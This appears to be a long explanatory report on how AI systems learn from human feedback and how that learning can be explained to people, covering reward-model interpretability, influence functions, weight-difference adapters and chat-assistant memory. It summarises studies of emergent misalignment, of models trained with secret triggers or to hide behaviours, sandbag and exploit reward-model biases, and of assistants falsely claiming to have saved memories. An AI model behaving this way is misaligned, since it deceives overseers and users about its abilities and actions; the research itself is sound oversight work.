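When a person prefers answer A to answer B, training under the Bradley–Terry rule moves the reward model's weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(1 - P)\,\nabla_\theta\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

$P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so a surprising choice changes the weights more. $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last factor, the *gradient*, lists how much a small change in each weight would widen the gap between the two scores. If the reward is a weighted sum of named features, the gradient is the difference between the options' features, and the rule is nearly the same as the one the robot arm used to learn from pushes.

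In a language model, the entries in that list have no names. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model by adjusting only a small add-on to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Even so, the gradient for one comparison had 42 million entries and took up 160 megabytes, and the training set contained 15,000 comparisons. The reward model then scores answers during a second round of training that adjusts the assistant, so each comparison affects the assistant's behaviour only indirectly.

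### Emergent misalignment

Training can also teach a model behavior far broader than its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model became less honest on a separate test.

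Researchers still disagree about why the lesson spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, the model picks up on the intent the examples imply, or the cause lies in the training process itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a finding that models trained on different bad examples converge on a similar internal representation of general misalignment. This broad solution fits the training examples better and is more stable than a narrow one. The model is therefore in much the same position as the coffee-carrying robot, whose owner meant to protect the laptop but whose behaviour also fitted a different rule.

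Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules but found no convincing one that taught the model the narrow task equally well and kept it better behaved elsewhere. They did find that the model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, a developer might get some warning before training, at least on the questions they had thought to test.

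Internal readings can also help undo some of the damage. In the financial-advice experiment, the researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original model's internal activity and shifted the misaligned model's activity along it. This reduced misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

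### What a dataset could teach

One way to catch an unwanted lesson is to look for it in the feedback before training. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a whole dataset of comparisons without deciding in advance what to look for.

Movva and colleagues first convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recurring parts, learns 32 typical differences, about four of which appear in any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a difference is strong and describes it in words, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to new pairs, and they discard it if it doesn't match. Finally, they estimate how each difference affects people's choices, holding answer length constant.

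The first two steps show how the answers differ, and therefore which preferences the dataset can measure. They don't use people's choices, so a developer can check this before paying anyone to compare the answers.

The last step shows what people's choices favoured. These are some of the differences it found in four datasets:

| Source of the comparisons | Difference between the answers | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
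|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, collected by Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment, on values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

A developer who combined the LMArena and Anthropic data would teach a model contradictory lessons about refusals. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, a reward model's safety score improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. Of the methods in use, this one gives a developer the clearest way to act, because labels are much easier to change than weights.

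The named differences carry about two-thirds of the information that a full reward model could extract about people's choices. Movva and colleagues also compared them directly with reasons that some annotators had written down, a check that is rarely done. At least one of the four differences found in a pair matched the person's own reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four differences picked at random from those absent in the pair. Some mismatches probably reflect vague or mistaken reasons, since people often struggle to explain their choices.

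An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025), compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their features outperform it. Both methods describe the feedback, but a model may learn something else from it. "Contains insecure code" would accurately describe the data in Betley and colleagues' experiment, but no one reading that description would have expected the model's answers on other subjects.

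### What a trained reward model rewards

Researchers can test what a reward model learned by changing an answer and seeing whether its score moves. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a language model trained to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Suppose two answers both say that a system should reach about 70% accuracy, but one adds a confidence level of "80–90%" and gets the higher score. A possible explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with precise statements of confidence, even invented ones. Another language model tests this explanation by adding such a statement to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls.

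The researchers also use this test to train the explainer, by generating several explanations for each pair and training it to produce ones like those that pass. For one reward model, 48% of new explanations from the best version of the explainer passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, the pass rate was 38–48%.

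More than half of the explanations therefore failed, yet they predicted which answer the reward model had preferred 82–92% of the time. An explanation can predict correctly without naming the cause. For example, an explanation that cites confidence can do so if confident answers tend to be longer and the reward model is responding to length. Some correct explanations may also have failed because the rewriting changed too little, or changed something else as well.

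He, Wu and colleagues used the explanations to find six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding and for restating the user's question. They then added these features to the worse answer in existing comparisons and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better one. The table shows the models' scores on a test of whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model. To see whether any extra data would have helped, the researchers trained other copies on the same number of ordinary comparisons.

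| Reward model | Before | After ordinary comparisons | After targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data accounted for more than half of each gain. Knowing the habits added another 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points, so the explanations helped, but less than the overall improvement suggests.

Another approach is to try every possible short answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. One model scored "LOVE" highest. Its lowest-scoring answers included "killers" and "Hitler",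 but also "blacks" and "pathologist".

Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused the low scores for some groups. If people consistently reject answers that insult a group, a reward model could learn to give low scores to any mention of that group. This would seriously misrepresent what those people meant, and they would have no way of noticing. Reward models built for similar purposes also differed widely in their rankings, so a developer can't assume that a finding about one applies to another.

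An exhaustive search doesn't need a list of suspected faults, but it covers only single-token answers. There are too many longer sequences to try them all, so Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to look for high- and low-scoring ones. Neither these searches nor *RewardExplainer* identifies the comparisons that taught a model to score as it does. A developer can act on the results by adding corrective data, but can't correct the original mistake directly.

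In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from a reward model's internal activity whether an answer was harmful, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or wordy. The probes were right 79.6% of the time on average for the best 8-billion-parameter reward model and 75.2% for an ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size, so most of the information was evidently available without reward-model training. A probe can show that a model represents correctness, but not that the model learned to do so from people's feedback or that the representation affects the score.

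*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* comes closer to examining what a model learned from feedback. It trains probes to estimate the feedback signal from a fine-tuned model's activations, then compares the estimate with the real feedback.

### Rewards built from named concepts

Explaining a reward model would be easier if its score had to pass through concepts that people can name. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, build one this way:

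$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the user's request and $y$ is the answer. One part of the network scores the answer on ten concepts $c_k$, including correctness, safety and readability. Another part sets the weight $w_k$ of each concept for that request. If one answer is 0.5 points more correct and the other is 1 point more readable, and the weights are 2 and 0.5, the first gains 1 point for correctness and loses 0.5 for readability. A developer can see why the first answer scored higher and which weight to question.

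This is the same kind of weighted sum that robots use, except that the network must learn the features as well as the weights. Learning the features requires extra labels that mark which answer is better on each concept. Laguna and colleagues choose which labels to request by expected information gain, much as a robot chooses its questions. Their model learned the concepts faster than it did with randomly chosen labels, and it predicted preferences about as well.

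GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so "correctness" in this model depends on how GPT-4o applied the term. If the network learned to score confident-sounding answers as more correct, its explanation would still give correctness as the reason an answer won, and a reader could miss the error. The ten concepts may also leave out what mattered to the person.

Even so, this design is well suited to reporting on individual choices, because a system could show how one comparison changed ten concept weights. It couldn't usefully do that for 42 million unnamed weights. The experiments tested how accurately the model learned the concepts and preferences, but not whether a person could use such a display to catch a mistake.

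### Tracing a fault to single comparisons

*Influence functions* estimate how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min and colleagues apply them to comparisons. For a comparison $d_i$, the influence on a chosen set of test comparisons is

$$I(d_i) = -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d_i)$$

$\ell(d_i)$ is the model's error on that comparison and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its error on the test set. $H$ describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change, which allows for the effect of the other training data. The comparison makes the model worse on the test if the result is positive and better if it is negative.

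Our example is a reward model with only two weights, one for accuracy and one for length. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out $H$ and assume the model currently gives both answers in every pair an equal chance of winning. In one test, the shorter of two equally accurate answers wins, and in the other, the more accurate of two equally long answers wins.

| What the person preferred | Influence on the test of brevity | Influence on the test of accuracy |
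|---|---|---|
| A longer answer, equally accurate | +0.25 | 0 |
| A more accurate answer, equally long | 0 | −0.25 |
| A longer and more accurate answer | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The person in the last row may have wanted accuracy and put up with the length. Their choice looks like a mistake if the test is brevity, but helpful if the test is accuracy. An influence score always depends on the test somebody chose, so it can identify the feedback behind a suspected fault, but it doesn't show what the person meant or what else the model learned.

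Min and colleagues tested the method by corrupting feedback. They reversed 6.56% of the 15,000 choices to favour longer answers and, in a separate experiment, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence scores were better at identifying the reversed choices than GPT-4o or several methods for detecting outliers. The tests used 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred concise, helpful answers and 171 in which they had preferred answers without flattery.

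Human annotators then checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in the original data and judged 47 of them mislabelled. That is accurate enough to help reviewers choose what to check, but automatically deleting everything flagged would also remove a lot of good feedback.

The method is also becoming less computationally demanding. The full gradients for 15,000 comparisons would take up 2.4 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which brings the total below 4 gigabytes, and can then calculate influence within seconds. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applies the same family of methods to about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries to decide which ones to remove.

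Influence scores can also help the person who gave the feedback. In a simulation, Min and colleagues had an expert, Alice, label the test comparisons and a less skilled labeller, Bob, label the training data. The scores showed which of Bob's choices moved the model away from Alice's judgement, and Bob could use them to change how he weighed the qualities of an answer. This approach treats any disagreement as Bob's mistake, which makes sense for factual accuracy but less sense when two people want different things.

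For emergent misalignment, it is useful to know which training examples led to the harmful answers. *Follow the Gradient* investigates whether the gradients of insecure-code examples point in the same direction as those of the misaligned model's harmful outputs. Someone must see a harmful output before making this comparison.

### Turning weight changes into words

Training changes a model's weights in a measurable way, so researchers have tried to train other networks to describe the change directly. They make many copies of a model, teach each copy something known, and use the copies as training examples for these networks.

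*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) introduces *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, which trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes a modified model answer questions about its own modification. The researchers created 4,760 modifications, each causing a model to bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A judge rated the guesses at the topic on a five-point scale. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the guesses averaged 4.76 with the adapter, compared with 1.21 when the researchers just asked the modified model what it had been trained on.

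In a second test, each copy learned from 100 news stories based on the same unstated headline, and a new adapter trained to recover the headline averaged 4.22. Each adapter worked only on the task it was trained for. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics.

The adapters also never recovered the secret codes in 100 attempts for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suspect that reporting a code is harder than reporting a topic, because the network has learned to produce the topic but would have to work backwards to the code from whatever detects it. An overseer might learn that a model had picked up a bad habit, but not when it would appear.

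Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter model and a wider range of practice material. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave and deny it. An automated investigator with access to the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

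The adapter also describes behaviours that a model doesn't have. One test used two models that *sandbag*, meaning they secretly underperform on purpose. The adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33% of its answers about them, but also in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten were sandbagging, a single answer that mentioned it would be right only about 19% of the time.

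The adapter's account of a model with many habits was also incomplete. The model had learned 52 specific tricks for exploiting the biases of a reward model. The adapter's account included 16 of them but not the model's overall aim of scoring well. A developer relying on this account could train against those 16 tricks and leave the aim in place.

This kind of adapter describes the result of an entire training run. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) tries to come closer to a report on a single lesson. The researchers taught each of several copies of Qwen3-14B one fact or behaviour and kept only the resulting change in weights. They then added that change to a separate copy, the Reader, and trained it to describe what the change contained. Every question was general, such as what knowledge had just changed, so it gave no hint of the answer. In a quarter of the training cases, the change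 was empty or random, and the Reader was trained to report that it had found nothing.

On new changes, the Reader produced a correct description within 100 attempts for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Chen, Lin and Shao had screened out changes that didn't work, so those weren't the reason for the poor results. Even these figures overstate how useful the Reader would be as a source of reports, because an overseer who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 100 descriptions is correct.

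The Reader was better at recognising a description than at producing one. It assigned the correct description a higher probability with the matching change than with another change of the same kind. The difference averaged 0.1255 in log probability per token, which would make a 20-token description about 12 times as probable. It may therefore be more practical for an overseer to propose an interpretation for the Reader to score, although someone would first have to think of the right one.

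The same signal can guide changes to the original model. Chen, Lin and Shao wrote a sentence saying that the model had learned to refuse harmful requests, and used the Reader to find related parts of its weights. Removing 0.5% of the eligible rows raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1%. Using a sentence with the opposite meaning lowered it to 55.4%. The effects are modest, and the researchers identified refusals by looking for set phrases, but an overseer could in principle correct the model in words without supplying new examples.

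### How near is this to a report on each comparison?

Overseers have no reliable method yet for describing in words what one comparison taught a language model. Developers could assemble a partial report from existing tools, using Movva and colleagues' features to identify the main differences between the two answers and an influence score to estimate how the choice affected the model's performance on a particular test. The result might be a statement such as "You preferred the longer answer, which made the model slightly worse at recognising good short ones." This would help with faults that developers already test for, but it would probably have missed emergent misalignment unless someone had thought to test the model on unrelated subjects.

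The *Imprint Reader* wouldn't fill this gap even if its success rate were higher. For each fact or behaviour, the researchers write a set of questions and answers and train the model on them for 64 steps. A single comparison among 15,000 changes the model much less, and its effect depends on the rest of the data.

A report on each batch of feedback looks more achievable. A developer could train on a few hundred comparisons, save the change in weights, and have an adapter describe that change before training continues. Goel and colleagues' adapter does something similar when it recovers a headline from the combined effect of 100 stories. If a description looked wrong, the developer could undo the batch and use influence scores to find the comparisons responsible. Nobody has shown that this works on ordinary preference data, where a batch contains many weak and conflicting signals.

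The report would also have to reach someone who could judge it. A robot's teacher gives the correction and sees the result. For chat assistants, paid annotators or members of the public usually compare the answers, while developers examine the model. The developers may learn that the model now disfavors sustainability advice without knowing whether people objected to the subject or found those answers preachy. The people who compared the answers could tell them, but don't see the report.

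## What do chat assistants tell users when they update a memory?

When a chat assistant draws a conclusion about a user from a remark, it stores that conclusion in memory in ordinary language. The user who made the remark can judge whether the conclusion is right, but only if they see it. Companies have changed how much they show users several times since 2024.

### How an assistant's memory works

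For this kind of memory, the assistant's software stores text about the user outside the model and adds it to the model's *context*, the text the model processes before it answers. The model's weights don't change. If the stored text includes "is vegetarian", the model receives that along with a request for dinner ideas, much as if the user had typed it again.

The text can come from saved entries, a running summary or a search of old chats, and one assistant may use all three. The model writes saved entries as short notes during the conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) traces ChatGPT's notes to an internal tool called "bio", which the model uses to store, change or delete an entry. A separate process writes the running summary from many conversations and later revises it. In a search, the assistant looks through old chats for passages relevant to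 the new question.

A person could read any of this text. Saved entries are the easiest to report because each one appears just after a particular message. A summary may draw one conclusion from 20 conversations, so there is no obvious moment to mention it. With a search, the model may form a conclusion about the user only while writing an answer, and the software may never store it.

### From notices to background summaries

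OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In one example from *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish on it. Users could ask what ChatGPT remembered or open a list of its memories in the settings, but they had to think to check.

In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice that read "Memory updated" when ChatGPT changed its memory. Among the features of the major assistants, this is one of the closest to a report on each piece of feedback, since it links a new entry to the remark that prompted it. But to review what ChatGPT had picked up, the user had to hover over the notice and click through to the full list. The notice could also be wrong, as a user complained in the forum thread *Fails to update memory even though it says it has*.

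In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved entries, using the first version of a background process it calls "dreaming". From January 2026, an answer's sources included past chats that contributed to it. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a more capable version of dreaming that could replace the list of saved entries.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* attributes the change mainly to problems with the old list. ChatGPT added to the list only when it had a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something, and entries went out of date. A user who had mentioned a trip to Singapore might still get suggestions for Singapore restaurants long after coming home. The new process rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

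Few people would want a notice about that. But the same process can also revise, in the background, what ChatGPT has concluded about someone's tastes or circumstances. OpenAI tests whether the system recalls useful facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. These tests don't measure whether a user could find a wrong inference.

Users review the results on a summary page instead of the full list. OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that can leave out details that are less relevant or that it considers unsuitable for a summary, so a user who finds no mistakes there can't conclude that ChatGPT has made none. Some users objected to losing the list. In another forum thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person had been using the entries as a "lightweight configuration layer", which depends on knowing exactly what each one contains. Users can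 switch back where OpenAI offers the option.

### What ChatGPT shows now

ChatGPT still tells users when it adds or updates a saved entry, according to OpenAI's help page about the yearly recap feature. The main help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes no such notice for changes to the background summary.

OpenAI describes a "Sources" button that may appear below an answer and can show which past chat, saved memory, file or connected email contributed to it. Depending on the source, the user may be able to open it, correct it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer.

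ChatGPT therefore reports what the background process learns mainly when it uses a memory, rather than when it forms one. This helps users because they see the memory next to its effect and need to check only the memories that matter to the current answer. It also comes closer to reporting the enacted inference, since an entry in a list may never influence anything.

The disadvantage is that an inference from March may first appear under an answer in October, when the user has forgotten the conversation behind it. Some mistakes also give the user no reason to check. If ChatGPT has wrongly concluded that someone dislikes museums, it may plan them a holiday without any, and the plan will look normal.

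An assistant can also report an inference in its answer. In OpenAI's demonstration of the new memory, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore. ChatGPT lists what it will take into account, including a need for strong air conditioning, then advises against food-stall centres on the first night because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The user can see the inference and its effect together, and can object in the next message. OpenAI chose this example, though, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT explains itself this way.

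A user who finds a mistake can correct the summary in words or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from, and the information anywhere else it appears.

### How Claude and Gemini compare

Claude's memory has moved in the opposite direction, from a background summary to separate entries. In the older version, which some business customers still have, Claude summarises a user's chats and updates the summary every 24 hours. The new version saves information during the conversation as a set of short files, one for each topic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates this version to 25 August. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere,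 and you decide what's in it*, everything Claude remembers is in these files, where users can read, edit or delete it. That is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its summary. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, but users can see the search in the conversation, and the answer links to the chats it used.

Claude saves most topics without being asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes notices only for sensitive topics, such as health, religion and politics, which Claude doesn't save by default. The first time Claude declines to save one, it shows a notice that lets the user allow them. Once the user allows them, it shows a notice each time it saves one. Older versions of the phone app can't display these notices, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics there at all. Other designs could copy this strict rule of not keeping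 a memory that the assistant can't report.

A memory's sensitivity is a sensible basis for protecting privacy but a poor guide to whether the memory is correct. If someone tells Claude about a gluten allergy, that memory is sensitive and almost certainly correct. If Claude concludes from one hurried request that someone always wants short answers, that memory isn't sensitive, but it may well be wrong and could affect every later conversation.

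Gemini's oldest form of memory contains only what users ask it to keep. They type it into the settings or tell Gemini to remember it, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. When Gemini uses this information, the answer usually shows the label "Your saved info", though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Gemini can also draw on past chats, a feature that began to reach free users outside Europe in February 2026. Users can ask afterwards whether an answer used information from past chats (9to5Google, 2026), but they have to suspect that it did before they think to ask, and Gemini may not describe its own work accurately.

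| Memory | Who decides to save something | What the user sees at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved entries | The user or ChatGPT | A notice |
| ChatGPT, background summary | ChatGPT | No notice described |
| Claude, ordinary topics | The user or Claude | No notice described |
| Claude, sensitive topics | The user or Claude, once the user has allowed them | A notice each time |
| Gemini, saved information | The user | The user has just asked for it |
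| Gemini, past chats | Gemini | No notice described |

None of the three companies describes an assistant that asks the user to approve each entry before saving it. Claude comes closest when it first notifies the user about sensitive topics, but it asks about a whole category rather than each entry.

Coding assistants keep similar notes. Claude Academy, an unofficial course on Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, describes text files that grow as the assistant works on a project. In its example, one file holds facts about the programmer, such as a preferred coding style, and another holds corrections the programmer has made. The programmer can open these files like any others. A file of corrections is a promising format for reports because each line could show how the assistant interpreted one piece of feedback.

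### Who starts a memory, and is it right?

Dash and colleagues studied where users' ChatGPT memories came from. They recruited 80 regular users, nearly all in the United States and Europe, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to the study. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Dash and colleagues found such a request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched for particular words, such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they would have missed an instruction like "from now on, answer in French". But they would have to have missed hundreds of requests to change the finding that ChatGPT created most entries unasked. OpenAI's main help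 page now explains that ChatGPT may also save details it considers useful.

The study also tested whether the entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each entry.

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Users with any memory entries had about 32 on average, so around three of those would be weakly supported or worse. One person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That's a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for someone else. Another asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. GPT-4o classified this as a logical inference.

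These ratings could be wrong in either direction. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time, but some entries got low ratings only because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Other ratings may be too high because the history GPT-4o consulted included earlier memories. If ChatGPT based a new entry on a mistaken earlier one, the new entry could count as well supported. When GPT-4o saw only the message that triggered the entry, its average rating fell from 4.25 out of 5 to 3.41, though much of that drop is probably because users had given the relevant facts earlier.

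Memories also contained more private information than OpenAI's statements suggested. In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. In the study, 35% of participants had health information in their memories. This figure is approximate because the study also used GPT-4o to identify private information, and GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time.

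In conversations where ChatGPT saved any memories, it did so for about one in every 11 messages. A notice each time would give people plenty of chances to correct ChatGPT, although they might soon stop reading the notices. The study didn't measure how often people opened a notice or changed a memory.

Dash and colleagues propose warning people before they send a message. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts what a memory system might conclude from the message and suggests less personal wording. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as more private. Users would learn what their words might reveal, but the warning is only a prediction and could be wrong, because the tool imitates ChatGPT's memory imperfectly. The new wording also leaves out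 facts the assistant might need to give good advice.

### What users think memory is

People can't check a memory if they don't know it exists. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about memory in chat assistants, using ChatGPT as the main example. Some thought that an assistant remembered things only within one conversation. Others thought it added their chats to the model's training data, where other people might be able to retrieve them. A third group thought, roughly correctly, that the assistant selects or summarises points and stores them separately. Many admitted that they didn't know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

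Users who believe that memory ends with the conversation have no reason to open a summary page, and those who think their chats have become part of the model may see no point in editing a list of memories. A notice in the conversation would correct both beliefs without requiring users to look for anything.

The participants wanted to consent before the assistant saved a memory, to edit and delete entries, and to control what the assistant inferred about them. They were describing an ideal system, and people often ask for more control than they later use. The interviews can't show whether participants would have kept approving entries after the first week.

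### Stated facts and inferred traits

Telling users what the assistant inferred is a very different kind of report from repeating what they said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write to her manager to request sick leave. "Alice asked for sick leave" repeats what she said. The assistant could also infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she mentioned.

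Inferences are more worth checking than facts the user stated. Alice will nearly always agree when she reads that she asked for sick leave, and she learns only that the assistant kept the information. But if it inferred that she's afraid of her manager, reading this gives her a first chance to deny it. An inferred trait can also affect far more answers than a single fact. Amanda Caswell makes a similar point about OpenAI's background process in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. She writes that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, while a wrong assumption shapes later answers and is the hardest mistake to see.

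To find out how people react to such inferences, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer. It extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history, has a language model infer traits, habits, relationships and goals from them, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their own results, then rated 12 inferences each, except for one who rated 11, for a total of 215. The participants chose half of these inferences because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they seemed the most sensitive.

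The 18 participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate. Their average scores were 4.33 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Most of the inferences that made people uncomfortable were inaccurate. Of the 215 inferences, 22 (10.2%) were inaccurate and uncomfortable, while 15 (7%) were accurate but uncomfortable. The rates differ more than these counts because far more inferences were accurate than inaccurate. People were uncomfortable with about 65% of the inferences they rated inaccurate and only 9% of those they rated accurate.

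The tool made familiar kinds of mistakes. When one participant pasted a job description into a chat, the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. It gave another participant someone else's name. It also treated a third participant's single request as a habit, and she wanted to reply, "Like, I only asked you one time." The job description mistake is a reason to be cautious about the ratings in the study by Dash and colleagues, because a memory can match the words in a chat perfectly and still not be true of the user.

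Surprise made people less comfortable even when they didn't consider the inference intrusive. The 23 inferences that were both surprising and intrusive averaged 1.74 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising and 4.82 for those that were neither. People are seldom surprised to read what they have just said, so a disclosed inference is likely to be less welcome than a repeated fact. The study didn't ask people to rate repeated facts, so it can't show how large the difference is.

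Accurate inferences could also be unwelcome. Participants saw no use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another felt that an inference about gender identity, drawn from questions about legal records, was "a little bit of a violation". A third was shocked to realise how much she had told OpenAI about a difficult period when she was caring for someone while studying. The report probably helped her, but it was still unpleasant to read.

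The researchers' tool produced the inferences, so they show what an assistant could conclude from someone's chats, but ChatGPT may not have stored any of them. The selection favoured striking and sensitive inferences, which probably increased discomfort. People also explored the tool only once, in a 90-minute session with a researcher, and might be less curious if an assistant interrupted them with a new inference every day.

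Participants wanted to correct or withdraw the inferences they disliked that were wrong. When a disliked inference was right, some were content for the system to keep it but wanted to limit who could use it. On average, they rated their comfort with the AI company using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf.

With a single delete button, an assistant can't tell whether a user thinks an entry is wrong or just doesn't want it kept. If a user sees an accurate entry about their gender identity and deletes it, an assistant that learns from deletions could easily conclude that the entry was false. Separate buttons for "this is wrong", "this was a one-off" and "this is true, but don't keep it" would prevent that mistake.

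## Can a system's own account of what it learned be trusted?

A user asks a chat assistant to stop using bullet points, and it replies, "Understood, I'll do that from now on." The reply would read the same whether or not anything had changed, so it may describe an update that never happened. The assistant may also have learned something without being able to tell what, so its account is a guess. Or training may have taught it to give whatever account people approve of. Because these failures have different causes, fixing one may not fix the others.

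### Claims to have saved something

In the forum thread *GPT Memory Bug*, a ChatGPT user describes seeing "Updated saved memory" in the chat and then finding nothing in the list of memories. People in another thread, *ChatGPT reports updating memory but doesn't actually do it*, had the same problem, and one of them found that saving worked again after they cleared all their memories. This suggests that saving had been failing silently when the memory was full. A user in *Fails to update memory even though it says it has* noticed that ChatGPT did follow new instructions for the rest of the conversation. Those instructions were still in the model's context, so a user may not discover the failure until the next conversation.

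In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models falsely promise or claim to remember something. They sent 293 requests, including "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time," to four small open models. When the models had a memory tool, 10.4% of their replies said something had been saved when the model hadn't called the tool. When they had no memory and their instructions didn't mention this, they promised or claimed something they couldn't do in 82% of replies to requests to remember something.

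OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims of this kind in 5,860 replies. It also judged the replies, including its own, but the difference is large enough that the problem probably shrinks in stronger models. The test checked only whether a model had called the memory tool, not what it had written there, so an assistant that saved "loves shellfish" for the allergic user would have passed.

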